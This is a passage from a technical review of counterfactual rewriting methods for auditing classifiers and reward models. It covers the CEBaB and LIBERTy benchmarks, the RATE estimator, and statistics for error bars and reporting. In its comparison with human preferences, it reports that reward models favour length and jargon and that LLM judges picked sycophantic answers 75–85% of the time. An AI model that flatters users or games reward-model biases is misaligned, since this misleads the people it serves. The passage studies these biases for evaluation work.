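Five workers then labelled each text for all four aspects, and five rated it overall from 1 to 5 stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had the intended value. Two texts count as a pair only if they come from the same original and their labels differ for exactly one aspect. This rule excludes an edit to the food that also changed the service, but it doesn't detect changes in spelling, length or tone.

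The star ratings show how much each aspect matters to people. Abraham and colleagues compared them with the predictions of BERT, an older language model they trained to predict the ratings. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
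| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT gives service and ambiance more weight than people do. Perhaps good service usually came with good food in the reviews it was trained on, so it learned to treat one as a sign of the other.

### Measuring the error of an estimate

Abraham and colleagues call the effect for a single text the *individual causal concept effect*. If $f$ is the classifier, $x^{c}$ a text in which the concept has the value $c$, and $x^{c'}$ the human edit with the value $c'$, they estimate it as

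$$\widehat{\text{ICaCE}} = f(x^{c'}) - f(x^{c}).$$

The average of this effect over many texts is the *causal concept effect* (CaCE), which corresponds to an average treatment effect. An explanation method is evaluated by the average distance, over all pairs, between its estimate and the effect measured from the human edit.

A classifier returns a probability for each class, so an edit's effect is a list of changes in probability. There are several ways to measure the distance between the estimated and actual effects. Suppose a human edit changes the probabilities of negative, neutral and positive by (+0.5, +0.1, −0.6), and a method estimates (+0.25, +0.05, −0.3). The *cosine distance* compares only directions, which match here, so it is 0. The *Euclidean distance* is 0.39. The *norm difference* compares only sizes and is also 0.39, because the estimate is half as large as it should be. If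 the estimate had the right size but every sign wrong, the cosine distance would be 2 and the norm difference 0.

These were the errors for BERT in 2022, where lower is better.

| Method | Cosine | Euclidean | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Naive comparison of averages | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Regression on the aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
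| Another real review with the right labels | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

The last method is a simple form of matching. To estimate the effect of bad food on a review, it finds another review with bad food and the same labels for service, ambiance and noise, then compares the classifier's predictions for the two. Abraham and colleagues included it as a baseline, and it beat most of the more elaborate methods. CausaLM was at a disadvantage because it can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the classifiers are old and none of the methods used a language model to rewrite the text.

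### Rewriting against matching

Gat and colleagues added prompted rewriting to this comparison in 2023. They had ChatGPT rewrite each review to change one aspect, then compared the effect of that rewrite with the effect of the human edit. They averaged the three distances over five classifiers, including two Llama 2 models.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 |
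| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 |
| Matching on aspect labels | 0.58 |
| Random review with the target value | 0.66 |

Even without examples, ChatGPT's rewrites gave much better estimates than any matched review. This is the main evidence that model-written counterfactuals can replace human-written ones, at least for short reviews. The reference is a single human edit, and another person would have edited the review differently, so zero error isn't a realistic target.

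Gat and colleagues' own matching method performed best. They trained an encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector, to place each review close to ChatGPT's rewrites of it and far from rewrites that changed the wrong aspect. The method then searches a fixed collection for the nearest review with the target value. When they added the human edits to this collection, the error fell to 0.09. The encoder can therefore find a good counterfactual if the collection contains one, but ordinary collections rarely do.

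Gat and colleagues recommend matching when rewriting is too slow or expensive, since matching is up to 1,000 times faster. That speed matters for a system that has to explain each decision as it makes it, but an analyst who audits a reward model once has less reason to avoid rewriting.

The comparison was repeated on tweets, changing the writer's apparent age, gender or job. ChatGPT's error was 0.39, again lower than the best matching method's 0.59. But GPT-4 had written the reference edits, so this result may only show that two OpenAI models edit tweets in similar ways.

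### Getting the order right

An analyst may care less about the exact size of an effect than about which attribute matters more. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method *order-faithful* if it ranks any two concept changes correctly on average. With $S(C)$ for the method's estimate of the effect of change $C$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(C_2)] \iff \text{CaCE}(C_1) > \text{CaCE}(C_2).$$

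A method that halves every effect still passes. This makes the condition useful for reward models, whose scores have no common scale.

The proof, mentioned earlier, that approximate counterfactuals satisfy the condition assumes that rewrite errors average zero. A rewriter that polishes every text breaks this assumption and can make the estimates rank attributes in the wrong order. Suppose polishing adds 0.5 to the score of every rewrite. Attribute A has a true effect of 0.2 and appears in half of the responses. Attribute B has no effect and appears in 20% of them. The offset formula, $(1-2p)\,d$, gives single-rewrite estimates of 0.2 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for B, so B ranks above A even though it has no effect. RATE would rank the two correctly if its own assumptions hold.

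### Are human edits a good standard?

People make off-target changes too. In the sample pairs that Abraham and colleagues print, two workers edited the same review of a jazz brunch to change the service. The ambiance is "quiet" in one version and "quite" in the other, so one of the workers either introduced a typo or corrected one. Another worker had to add noise to a review that said, "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." The worker changed this to "an extremely loud restaurant", which removed the complaint about hotels.

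Some edits change far more than the aspect they target. For example, one edit of a review was supposed to make the ambiance negative, and another was supposed to leave it unstated. The first reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and most raters gave it 1 star. The second reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and most gave it 5. The dataset records this four-star gap as an effect of ambiance, although the average effect of that change is 0.91 stars. The labels don't reveal the problem, because a majority agreed that the second text doesn't mention ambiance.

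Editors also differ from one another. For 176 combinations of review and goal, the set contains two separate edits. In most cases, the two edits' final ratings differ by at most one star, which Abraham and colleagues consider a minor problem. That is reasonable for an average over hundreds of pairs, but one star is a large difference for a single pair, since even changing an aspect from negative to positive shifts the rating by less than one star on average for three of the four aspects.

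Human editors seem to leave weaker traces of their own style than language models do. Abraham and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the ten most productive workers had written a text, and it was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A set written by 183 editors also mixes their habits, whereas a single rewriter applies the same habits to every text.

Human edits can also give very different measures of a classifier's weaknesses depending on which part of the text people change. Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise pairs of sentences from a test of logical inference, in which a classifier decides whether a *hypothesis* follows from a *premise*, contradicts it or does neither. The workers could change the label by revising either sentence. A classifier trained on 500,000 original pairs was right on 90.4% of the originals, 74.3% of the pairs with a revised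 hypothesis and 54.3% of those with a revised premise.

Training on one kind of edit didn't transfer to the other either. A classifier trained only on revised premises scored 66.3% on revised premises but 50.1% on revised hypotheses. A classifier trained on fewer, unedited pairs scored 59.5% on the revised hypotheses, so human edits evidently have regularities of their own.

People told to change as little as possible tend to make simple changes. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, criticise minimal edits for this reason, whether people or programs make them. They generated looser counterfactuals that resemble the original but may reword much of it, and in some settings these were better than human edits for training sentiment classifiers. Varied wording helps a classifier generalise, but it doesn't make the counterfactuals better for measurement.

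### Counterfactuals from a specified causal model

Another way to get a reference is to generate the texts by a process whose causes are known. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that determine each concept from other concepts and random noise. Its three datasets consist of interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants.

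To create a text, the researchers draw a value for each concept from the equations, then choose a *persona* (facts about the writer) and a *template* (an outline taken from real text or a standard interview format). GPT-4o writes the text from these with its randomness switched off. To create the counterfactual, the researchers keep the noise, persona and template, set one concept to a new value, and recalculate every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the text again. The result is a *structural counterfactual*, which is exact by definition because GPT-4o is part of the process being studied. Toker and colleagues still call their references "silver" rather than gold because both the process and the texts are synthetic.

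On this benchmark, model-written counterfactuals lost their lead.

| Method | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy | Order-faithfulness on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model edits the text | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on concept labels | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on the classifier's task | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The CEBaB figures are from Gat and colleagues, with ChatGPT given no examples. The two sets of errors come from different texts and classifiers, so only the order within each column is meaningful. The last column shows how often a method correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the language models' edits did no better than guessing.

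Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they are good at imitating how people edit short texts, which isn't the same as reproducing what the causal process would have generated. Gat and colleagues' results support this, since their best rewriter was T5, a small model whose main advantage was its training on CEBaB's human edits.

But the reversal is weaker evidence against rewriting than it looks. Matching had an advantage because GPT-4o wrote the candidate texts by the same process as the references, which is rarely the case with real collections of text. The references also measure a different effect from the one RATE estimates. In the job-application data, gender affects the hiring label only through concepts such as education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender in the equations may also change the applicant's education. An editor who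 changed only the gender in the statement would have made the edit that RATE's estimand requires, but the benchmark would count it as an error. The best prompt that Toker and colleagues tried told the language model that such dependent concepts could vary, but it didn't include the equations, so the model could only guess by how much.

For RATE, a human edit is therefore closer to the right reference, despite its flaws. An analyst could adapt a structural benchmark by choosing a causal model in which the attribute affects only the text. For example, they could give GPT-4o a list of facts and a tone, have it write an answer, then change only the tone and have it write the answer again. Even then, GPT-4o might word the facts differently the second time, and the benchmark would count the new wording as part of the effect of tone.

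### Edits by people and by newer models

Several later studies compare human and model edits directly, but they compare the text rather than a score. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had three native English speakers rate edits meant to make rude or otherwise inappropriate arguments acceptable. A Llama model without special training averaged 4.42 out of 5 for how human its edits seemed, and training it to edit more like a person raised this only to 4.46. The raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the ratings can't distinguish editors of similar quality.

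*Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) compares wording instead. Prompted language models corrected false statements in summaries, and their corrections shared more wording with human corrections than those of an older model trained on human edits. Neither study shows that a reward model would score the human and model versions similarly, because two edits can seem equally human-written and still differ in a detail that changes the reward.

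Agreement is less likely when the instruction uses a subjective word. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025) reports that when Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, edited texts to be more "humorous", the edited text was judged more offensive than a control text in 99% of comparisons. A person given the same instruction would presumably try to avoid causing offence. If a reward model gave lower scores to the "humorous" versions, the analyst might conclude that it penalises humour when it actually penalises offensiveness.

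Edits to long texts are harder to check. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a language model inserted errors into whole research papers, and annotators judged whether each edit was minimal, plausible and damaging to the argument. They disagreed on 40% of the edits to conclusions and 33% of the edits to findings. They sometimes disagreed about whether inserting "significant" was a statistical claim. For restaurant reviews, by contrast, a majority of the workers nearly always agreed that an edit had worked.

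### From classifiers to reward models

The CEBaB pairs are easy to reuse with a reward model, because the edits don't depend on the model that scores them. An analyst could give the reviews to a reward model with a prompt such as "Write a restaurant review", and compare the effect of the human edits with RATE's estimate for the same originals. The measurement would also be simpler than for a classifier. A reward is a single number, so the Euclidean distance is the absolute difference between two effects, and the cosine distance shows only whether they have the same sign.

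Matching takes more care with a reward model than with a classifier. A classifier can score any review, but a reward model scores a response to a particular prompt, so a match has to answer the same prompt as the original. A dataset with one response per prompt therefore contains no matches. The analyst would have to sample many responses to each prompt from a chatbot, then pair formal answers with informal ones that are otherwise similar. Neither response would be a rewrite, so the pairs would have no rewrite artifacts, but they would still differ in whatever the matching method failed to account for.

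Abraham and colleagues could tell that BERT gave service too much weight because the star ratings provided an independent measure of how much it should matter. With a reward model, if 80 extra words raise the reward by 0.3, no equivalent label shows what the increase should have been. An analyst can use human edits to check whether 0.3 is the reward model's true response to length, but not whether the reward model should respond that strongly. That requires asking people which version they prefer, as a later section describes.

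It is also harder to confirm that an edit succeeded. Five people can quickly agree that a review now complains about the food. To judge whether a 400-word answer has become less helpful while remaining equally clear, they would have to read both versions closely, and they might still disagree.

It is unclear whether anyone has published human edits made for testing reward models in this way. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses edits to train a reward model for writing quality and has professional writers judge the texts that its editing system produces. But those edits replace any phrase that weakens the writing, so they change many attributes at once and can't isolate one.

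An analyst who commissions human-written counterfactuals to test RATE should have at least two people edit some of the same responses independently. Otherwise the analyst can't tell whether a gap between human and model estimates comes from the rewriter or from ordinary variation among human editors. CEBaB's workers earned 25 cents per edit, or about $3,200 for the whole set. GPT-4o could have produced as many rewrites for about $15 at the price Reber and colleagues paid.

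## How many rewrites are needed, and how should the result be reported?

A RATE estimate is an average over a sample of responses, so another sample would give a somewhat different number. The analyst can calculate this sampling error from the pairs. The choice of rewriter and instruction adds uncertainty that the usual formula for sampling error does not include.

### The standard error of a paired difference

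Write $\delta^i$ for the score with the attribute minus the score without it in pair $i$, and $\bar\delta$ for the mean over $n$ pairs. The standard error of the mean is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\delta^i - \bar\delta)^2}.$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same formula for comparing two chatbots on the same questions. The eight double-rewrite length differences from ELI5 given earlier have a mean of 0.0020, an $s$ of about 0.0074 and a standard error of about 0.0026. With only eight pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on each side of the mean instead of the usual 1.96, which gives the −0.004 to 0.008 quoted earlier.

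Treating the eight longer and eight shorter versions as unrelated texts would give a standard error of 0.0142, more than five times that of the paired analysis, because some topics score much higher than others in both versions. An unpaired analysis would need about 29 times as many texts to match the paired analysis's precision.

The single-rewrite interval for the same eight answers runs from 0.006 to 0.031. It is narrow and excludes zero, but it can still be wrong because it does not account for rewrite artifacts.

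### Choosing the number of pairs

To choose $n$ in advance, the analyst picks the smallest effect worth detecting, $\delta_{\min}$. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% *power* (the chance of detecting an effect of that size), Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\delta_{\min}^2}.$$

With $s = 0.0074$, detecting an effect of 0.002 takes 108 pairs. Detecting one half as large takes four times as many, about 430. The ATT and the ATU each require a separate 108 pairs. If only 10% of responses have the attribute, a random sample would have to contain about 1,080 responses to include 108 that do, so sampling the two groups separately and weighting them afterwards takes fewer responses.

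These figures are rough because eight pairs don't determine $s$ well. If the differences are roughly normal, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.005 to 0.015, which puts the required number between about 50 and 450. A pilot of 50 pairs would narrow that range considerably.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs made from responses to the same prompt often aren't, since a list may suit all of those responses or none. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between items from the same source. With 100 prompts, ten responses to each and $\rho = 0.3$, the factor is 3.7, so 1,000 pairs give about as much precision as 270 independent ones. The factor can be larger. In Qiu's test on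 mathematics problems, scores from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 when the problems came from ten templates, which is about a twelvefold increase in variance.

The simplest remedy is to use one response per prompt. Otherwise, the analyst can resample whole prompts, keeping all their responses and rewrites together, and recalculate the estimate each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases of a question this way.

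That study also sets *equivalence bounds* in advance, which an analyst needs to claim that an effect is negligible. An interval that includes zero isn't enough, because it may also include large effects. Suppose the analyst decides beforehand that any effect between −0.002 and 0.002 is too small to matter. The interval from the eight answers extends far beyond those bounds, so it doesn't show that the effect is negligible. With 108 pairs and a mean of 0.0002, the interval would run from about −0.0012 to 0.0016, which is within the bounds, and the analyst could reasonably call the effect negligible.

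### What the interval leaves out

A rewriter may produce a different text each time it receives the same response. When each response goes through the rewriter once, $s$ already includes this randomness, but the interval doesn't show how much the randomness contributes. Running both rewrites $K$ times per response and averaging the results reduces that contribution, and the average still counts as one observation. If the randomness accounts for half of the estimate's variance, running both rewrites twice lowers that variance by 25%, whereas spending the same money on new responses lowers it by 50%. Repeats are therefore mainly useful when responses are scarce.

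Adding more responses doesn't reduce the differences between rewriters or between instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied the equivalent problem with language models used as judges. In simulations based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, he calculated ordinary 95% intervals, each from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 matches, only 78% of these intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts, because more data narrowed each interval around the result for its judge and prompt.

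A simplified version of Messing's variance formula, without its interaction terms, can be adapted to rewrites:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rewriter}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{instruction}}}{V},$$

for $N$ responses, $M$ rewriters and $V$ instructions. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.0074 between responses, 0.003 between rewriters and 0.002 between instructions. The last two are invented.

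| Responses | Rewriters | Instructions | Total rewrites | SE from responses alone | Full SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0036 |
| 500 | 3 | 2 | 6,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0023 |
| 500 | 5 | 4 | 20,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 |

The second design takes about an eighth as many rewrites as the first and is more precise, though whether it is more precise in practice depends on the real variances. In one of Messing's applications, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Rewriters may behave differently, so it makes sense to run a small pilot that crosses every factor, as Messing advises.

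Instructions belong in the average only if they ask for the same edit, as "make this longer" and "lengthen this" do.

It's hard to estimate how much rewriters vary from only a few of them, and resampling them doesn't solve this. When Qiu resampled whole sources, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten sources and 53% of the time with two. It's better to treat each rewriter's estimate as one observation. If three rewriters give 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, the mean is 0.003 and the 95% interval runs from −0.002 to 0.008. With five rewriters and the same mean and spread, the interval would run from 0.0005 to 0.0055.

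The right interval depends on how far the audit's claim is meant to generalise. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a chatbot's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and shows that the two need different intervals. Similarly, the narrower interval is correct if an analyst reports only the effect as measured by one named rewriter, but the broader claim that "the reward model favours length" needs the wider interval. Neither interval accounts for a bias that all the rewriters share.

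### Three ways to state the effect

The **raw score difference** is in the reward model's own units. Subtraction removes the arbitrary zero point, but the size of a unit still varies between reward models. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would make the effect ten times as large without changing how the model ranks responses, so a difference of 0.02 under ArmoRM can't be compared directly with a difference of 0.2 under FsfairX.

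The Bradley-Terry formula converts a difference in reward into a preference probability, which rises by about 2.5 percentage points for each 0.1 points of difference near zero. The conversion makes little sense for ArmoRM, whose scores are probably on another scale. Its highest and lowest scores for the eight ELI5 originals differ by 0.062, which would mean that the best answer is preferred to the worst only 51.5% of the time.

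The **standardised difference**, or *Cohen's d*, divides the mean difference by a standard deviation. Reber and colleagues use it to compare reward models. The analyst has to specify which standard deviation was used, because the choice can change $d$ substantially. Dividing the mean difference of 0.0020 by the standard deviation of the eight original scores, 0.0255, gives $d = 0.08$. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the paired differences gives 0.28. The first is easier to interpret because it compares the effect with the ordinary spread of scores. That spread depends on the dataset, however, so the same effect looks smaller when the dataset mixes good and terrible answers.

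The **skew rate** is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the version with the attribute a higher score:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\delta^i > 0].$$

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses this measure, which also works for judges that only pick a winner. The measure counts ties against the attribute, so rewrites that leave the response unchanged lower the skew rate. It's better to report ties separately.

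These measures can disagree completely. Here are three invented sets of 100 pairs, with a standard deviation of 2 for the original scores.

| Differences | Mean | Cohen's $d$ | Skew rate | Average Bradley-Terry probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 pairs gain 0.5, 20 lose 2 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 52% |
| All 100 gain 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 100% | 51% |
| 20 gain 3, 80 lose 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20% | 54% |

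The first row could describe list formatting that slightly raises the scores of 80 factual answers and greatly lowers those of 20 condolence letters. A developer who uses the reward model to choose between the two versions would get the list 80% of the time. A chatbot that always used lists would gain no reward on average, but one that learned to use them only for factual questions would gain 0.5 on each. A report should give both the mean and the skew rate, preferably with a histogram of the differences, because the mean alone doesn't show the preference for lists in factual answers and the skew rate doesn't show how heavily the letters are penalized.

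Estimating a skew rate precisely takes many pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses 100 queries per attribute. Near 50%, a rate from 100 pairs has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. Narrowing it to 3 points either way takes nearly 1,100 pairs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the usual normal approximation understates uncertainty in small samples. In its simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The approximation also fails at the extremes, giving an interval of zero width if the reward model prefers the attribute in all 100 pairs. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 100 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.

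### What the rewrites cost

Reber and colleagues paid OpenAI's 2024 batch prices for GPT-4o, $1.25 per million input tokens and $5.00 per million output tokens. Their bill of roughly $60 for rewriting 25,000 reviews twice implies about 190 tokens in each direction per rewrite, if inputs and outputs were equally long. For other texts or prices, the cost in dollars is approximately

$$\text{cost} = 2n\,\frac{T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

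where $T$ is the number of tokens per rewrite and $p$ the current price per million. At the 2024 prices, 108 pairs of similar length would cost about 26 cents, and the design with 500 responses, three rewriters and two instructions about $7. Even a rewriter at ten times the price would bring that design to only $72. Reasoning models can cost more than their price per token suggests, because providers usually charge for the reasoning as well. An extra 1,000 output tokens per rewrite would have added $250 to the $60 bill.

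### What to put in the report

Standards for this kind of reporting are still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". For a rewrite-based audit, other people would need at least the following to repeat the work:

- the exact versions of the reward model and rewriter, with the rewriter's sampling settings
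- the dataset, the labelling method, the number of responses with and without the attribute, the number of distinct prompts, and any responses the analyst dropped
- the full text of both instructions, and whether the rewriter received the user's prompt
- the ATT, ATU and ATE with their standard errors, alongside the single-rewrite estimates
- the standard deviations of the original scores and of the differences, and the skew rate with its ties
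- whether the interval covers one rewriter or rewriters in general.

The analyst should also report how many instructions, attributes and reward models they tried. If an attribute has no effect but estimates vary between instructions with a standard deviation of 0.002, the largest of ten estimates will average about 0.003. An audit of five attributes in four reward models involves 20 tests. If every true effect were zero and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, adjusts for this with Holm's method, which in this case requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The adjustment covers every comparison the analyst made, including any left out of the report.

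Publishing the rewrites with their scores is probably the most useful step. If OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-4o that Reber and colleagues used, nobody could reproduce their rewrites exactly. Anyone who has the saved texts can score the same pairs with a new reward model, without paying for new rewrites.

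## What have rewrites shown about real reward models?

Researchers have applied language-model rewrites to at least twelve working reward models, and the results on length seem to conflict. Reber and colleagues found that length affected reward much less than the naive comparison suggests. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models favoured the longer version in 60% of pairs. Fein and colleagues found that several of the newest reward models score longer answers lower.

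### RATE on three reward models

Reber and colleagues tested FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, three open reward models that did well on the RewardBench benchmark. NCSOFT built OffsetBias to remove several suspected biases of FsfairX, including a preference for long responses. Reber and colleagues used ELI5 answers and IMDB reviews to estimate the effect of length on reward, HelpSteer responses for complexity and helpfulness, and mainly IMDB reviews for sentiment.

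For length, complexity and helpfulness, the naive estimates were much larger than RATE's. Confounding would produce this gap if the longer, more complex and more helpful responses in these datasets were also better in other ways, for example because their writers knew more about the subject.

For sentiment, the naive estimates were smaller than RATE's, so comparing unedited reviews understated the effect. Perhaps people who disliked a film explained their reasons in more detail, which would have raised the average reward for negative reviews.

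The eight IMDB reviews that Reber and colleagues print for sentiment show a difference in the same direction. Under ArmoRM, the five positive originals score 0.0033 lower on average than the three negative ones, but RATE estimates that positivity raises the score by 0.0075. One positive review, about scenes missing from a DVD, scores only 0.036, less than half the score of any other. Without it, the naive estimate rises from −0.0033 to +0.0079, while RATE's rises only from +0.0075 to +0.0097, because RATE compares versions of the same review. A large dataset would average out odd reviews like this one, but not systematic differences between positive and negative reviews.

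The result for helpfulness is the least convincing of the four. GPT-4o often couldn't make a response helpful again after removing its content, so RATE sometimes compared two unhelpful texts. Error in RATE therefore probably explains some of the gap between its estimate and the naive one.

Reber and colleagues also concluded that OffsetBias improves on FsfairX less than it first appears to. If FsfairX's scores depended only slightly on length, NCSOFT had little length bias to remove. They add that NCSOFT's changes may have introduced a penalty for complexity. A developer who relied on the naive comparison could therefore try to correct a bias that hardly exists and create another one.

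### Is length bias an artifact of naive evaluation?

Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluations. Their evidence comes from three reward models from 2024, tested on human-written film reviews and text from a Reddit forum. Their suggestion holds only if "length bias" means the effect of length alone, because the naive comparison correctly measures how much long responses outscore short ones.

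RATE could also have underestimated the effect of length, if GPT-4o couldn't restore the details it had cut from long answers.

The eight ELI5 answers discussed earlier give a rough idea of how much this could matter. For the four answers that started out long, RATE gives an average effect of zero and the single rewrite gives 0.0085. If lost detail explains the whole difference, 0.0085 is correct. Averaging it with RATE's estimate of 0.0041 for the four short answers then gives an overall effect of 0.0063, compared with 0.0020 from RATE alone and 0.0141 from the naive comparison. More than half of the naive estimate would still be spurious. Eight answers are too few to be conclusive, but they make it plausible that the main claim holds despite this error.

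### Five attributes compared with human preferences

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also examines whether people share the reward models' preferences. It covers length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each.

The queries for length, structure and jargon are short questions people asked chatbots on Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated queries in which the user expresses an opinion. For vagueness, they used 78 questions people had written about language-processing research and generated 22 similar ones.

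GPT-4o answered each query and rewrote its answer twice, as in RATE. The researchers scored the two rewrites with four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork preference data. They also asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro which rewrite was better.

Three people voted on each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the attributes, the voters were paid raters in the United States and Britain. For vagueness, they were authors of the paper, because the questions needed expert knowledge. These authors may have been able to tell which version was meant to be vague, so their votes are a less independent standard.

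The table gives the averages for the four reward models. "Disagreement" is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority chose different versions.

| Attribute | Reward models favour it | People favour it | Disagreement | Pairs with unanimous human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% | 40 of 95 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 14 of 89 |
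| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 29 of 91 |
| Sycophancy | slightly less than people | about 50% | 40.6% | 19 of 85 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less | over 50% | 56 of 98 |

The disagreement averages 39.4% over the five attributes. The limit for length follows from this average and the other four figures. The counts of unanimous votes follow from the paper's agreement scores and exclude pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split.

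The reward models and people favoured structured answers equally often. The reward models favoured longer answers, and answers with more jargon, about 26 percentage points more often than people did. With only 89 pairs, the human figure for length could be off by about 10 points either way, so the gap is probably real but the estimate of its size is rough.

A disagreement rate is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how lopsided the preferences are. If a reward model's choices were unrelated to people's, the rates in the table would still produce 19% disagreement for structure, 53% for length and 49% for jargon. The reward models disagreed with people less often than this on structure and length, but not on jargon, so their choices on jargon are almost useless for predicting which of the two versions people would prefer.

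The human votes were also noisy, especially for length, where all three raters chose the same version in only 14 of 89 pairs. If each rater had a 60% chance of choosing the version that most people would prefer, a majority of three would choose it 65% of the time. A reward model that always chose that version would then still disagree with 35% of the recorded majorities, so much of the 39.4% disagreement could come from noise in the votes. The gaps between the first two columns are better evidence that the reward model and people differ, because random votes would pull the human rates towards 50%. For length and jargon, this would make people's dislike look weaker than it is.

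The three judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models didn't have this fault, so results for judges can't replace results for reward models.

### What the one-way design measures

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* always adds the attribute first and removes it second. In RATE's terms, every original counts as lacking the attribute, so the study estimates something like an ATU, though it reports a share of pairs rather than an average change in score. It shows what happens when a rewriter adds jargon to ordinary GPT-4o answers, but not what happens when a rewriter removes jargon from answers whose writers chose to use it, perhaps because the user was an expert.

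Some of the originals may also have had the attribute already. GPT-4o often answers questions with lists, so the first rewrite may have had little structure left to add. One advantage of starting from GPT-4o's own answers is that any reward bonus for its style should largely cancel out.

The appendix gives exactly the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy, probably because of a copying error. If GPT-4o actually received that instruction, the rewrites meant to remove structure may have kept their lists, and the 89.5% would measure something other than formatting.

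### Longer solutions to maths problems

Fein and colleagues tested length on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose solutions can be made longer while keeping the answer correct. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution "in a much more verbose way", which raised their average to 477 words.

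They then measured how often each of five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
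| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The oldest of the five, the DeBERTa model from 2023, couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it strongly favoured verbose ones. The four newer reward models did the opposite. Fein and colleagues point out that developers had curated these models' training data to prevent a preference for long responses, and suggest that the developers overcorrected.

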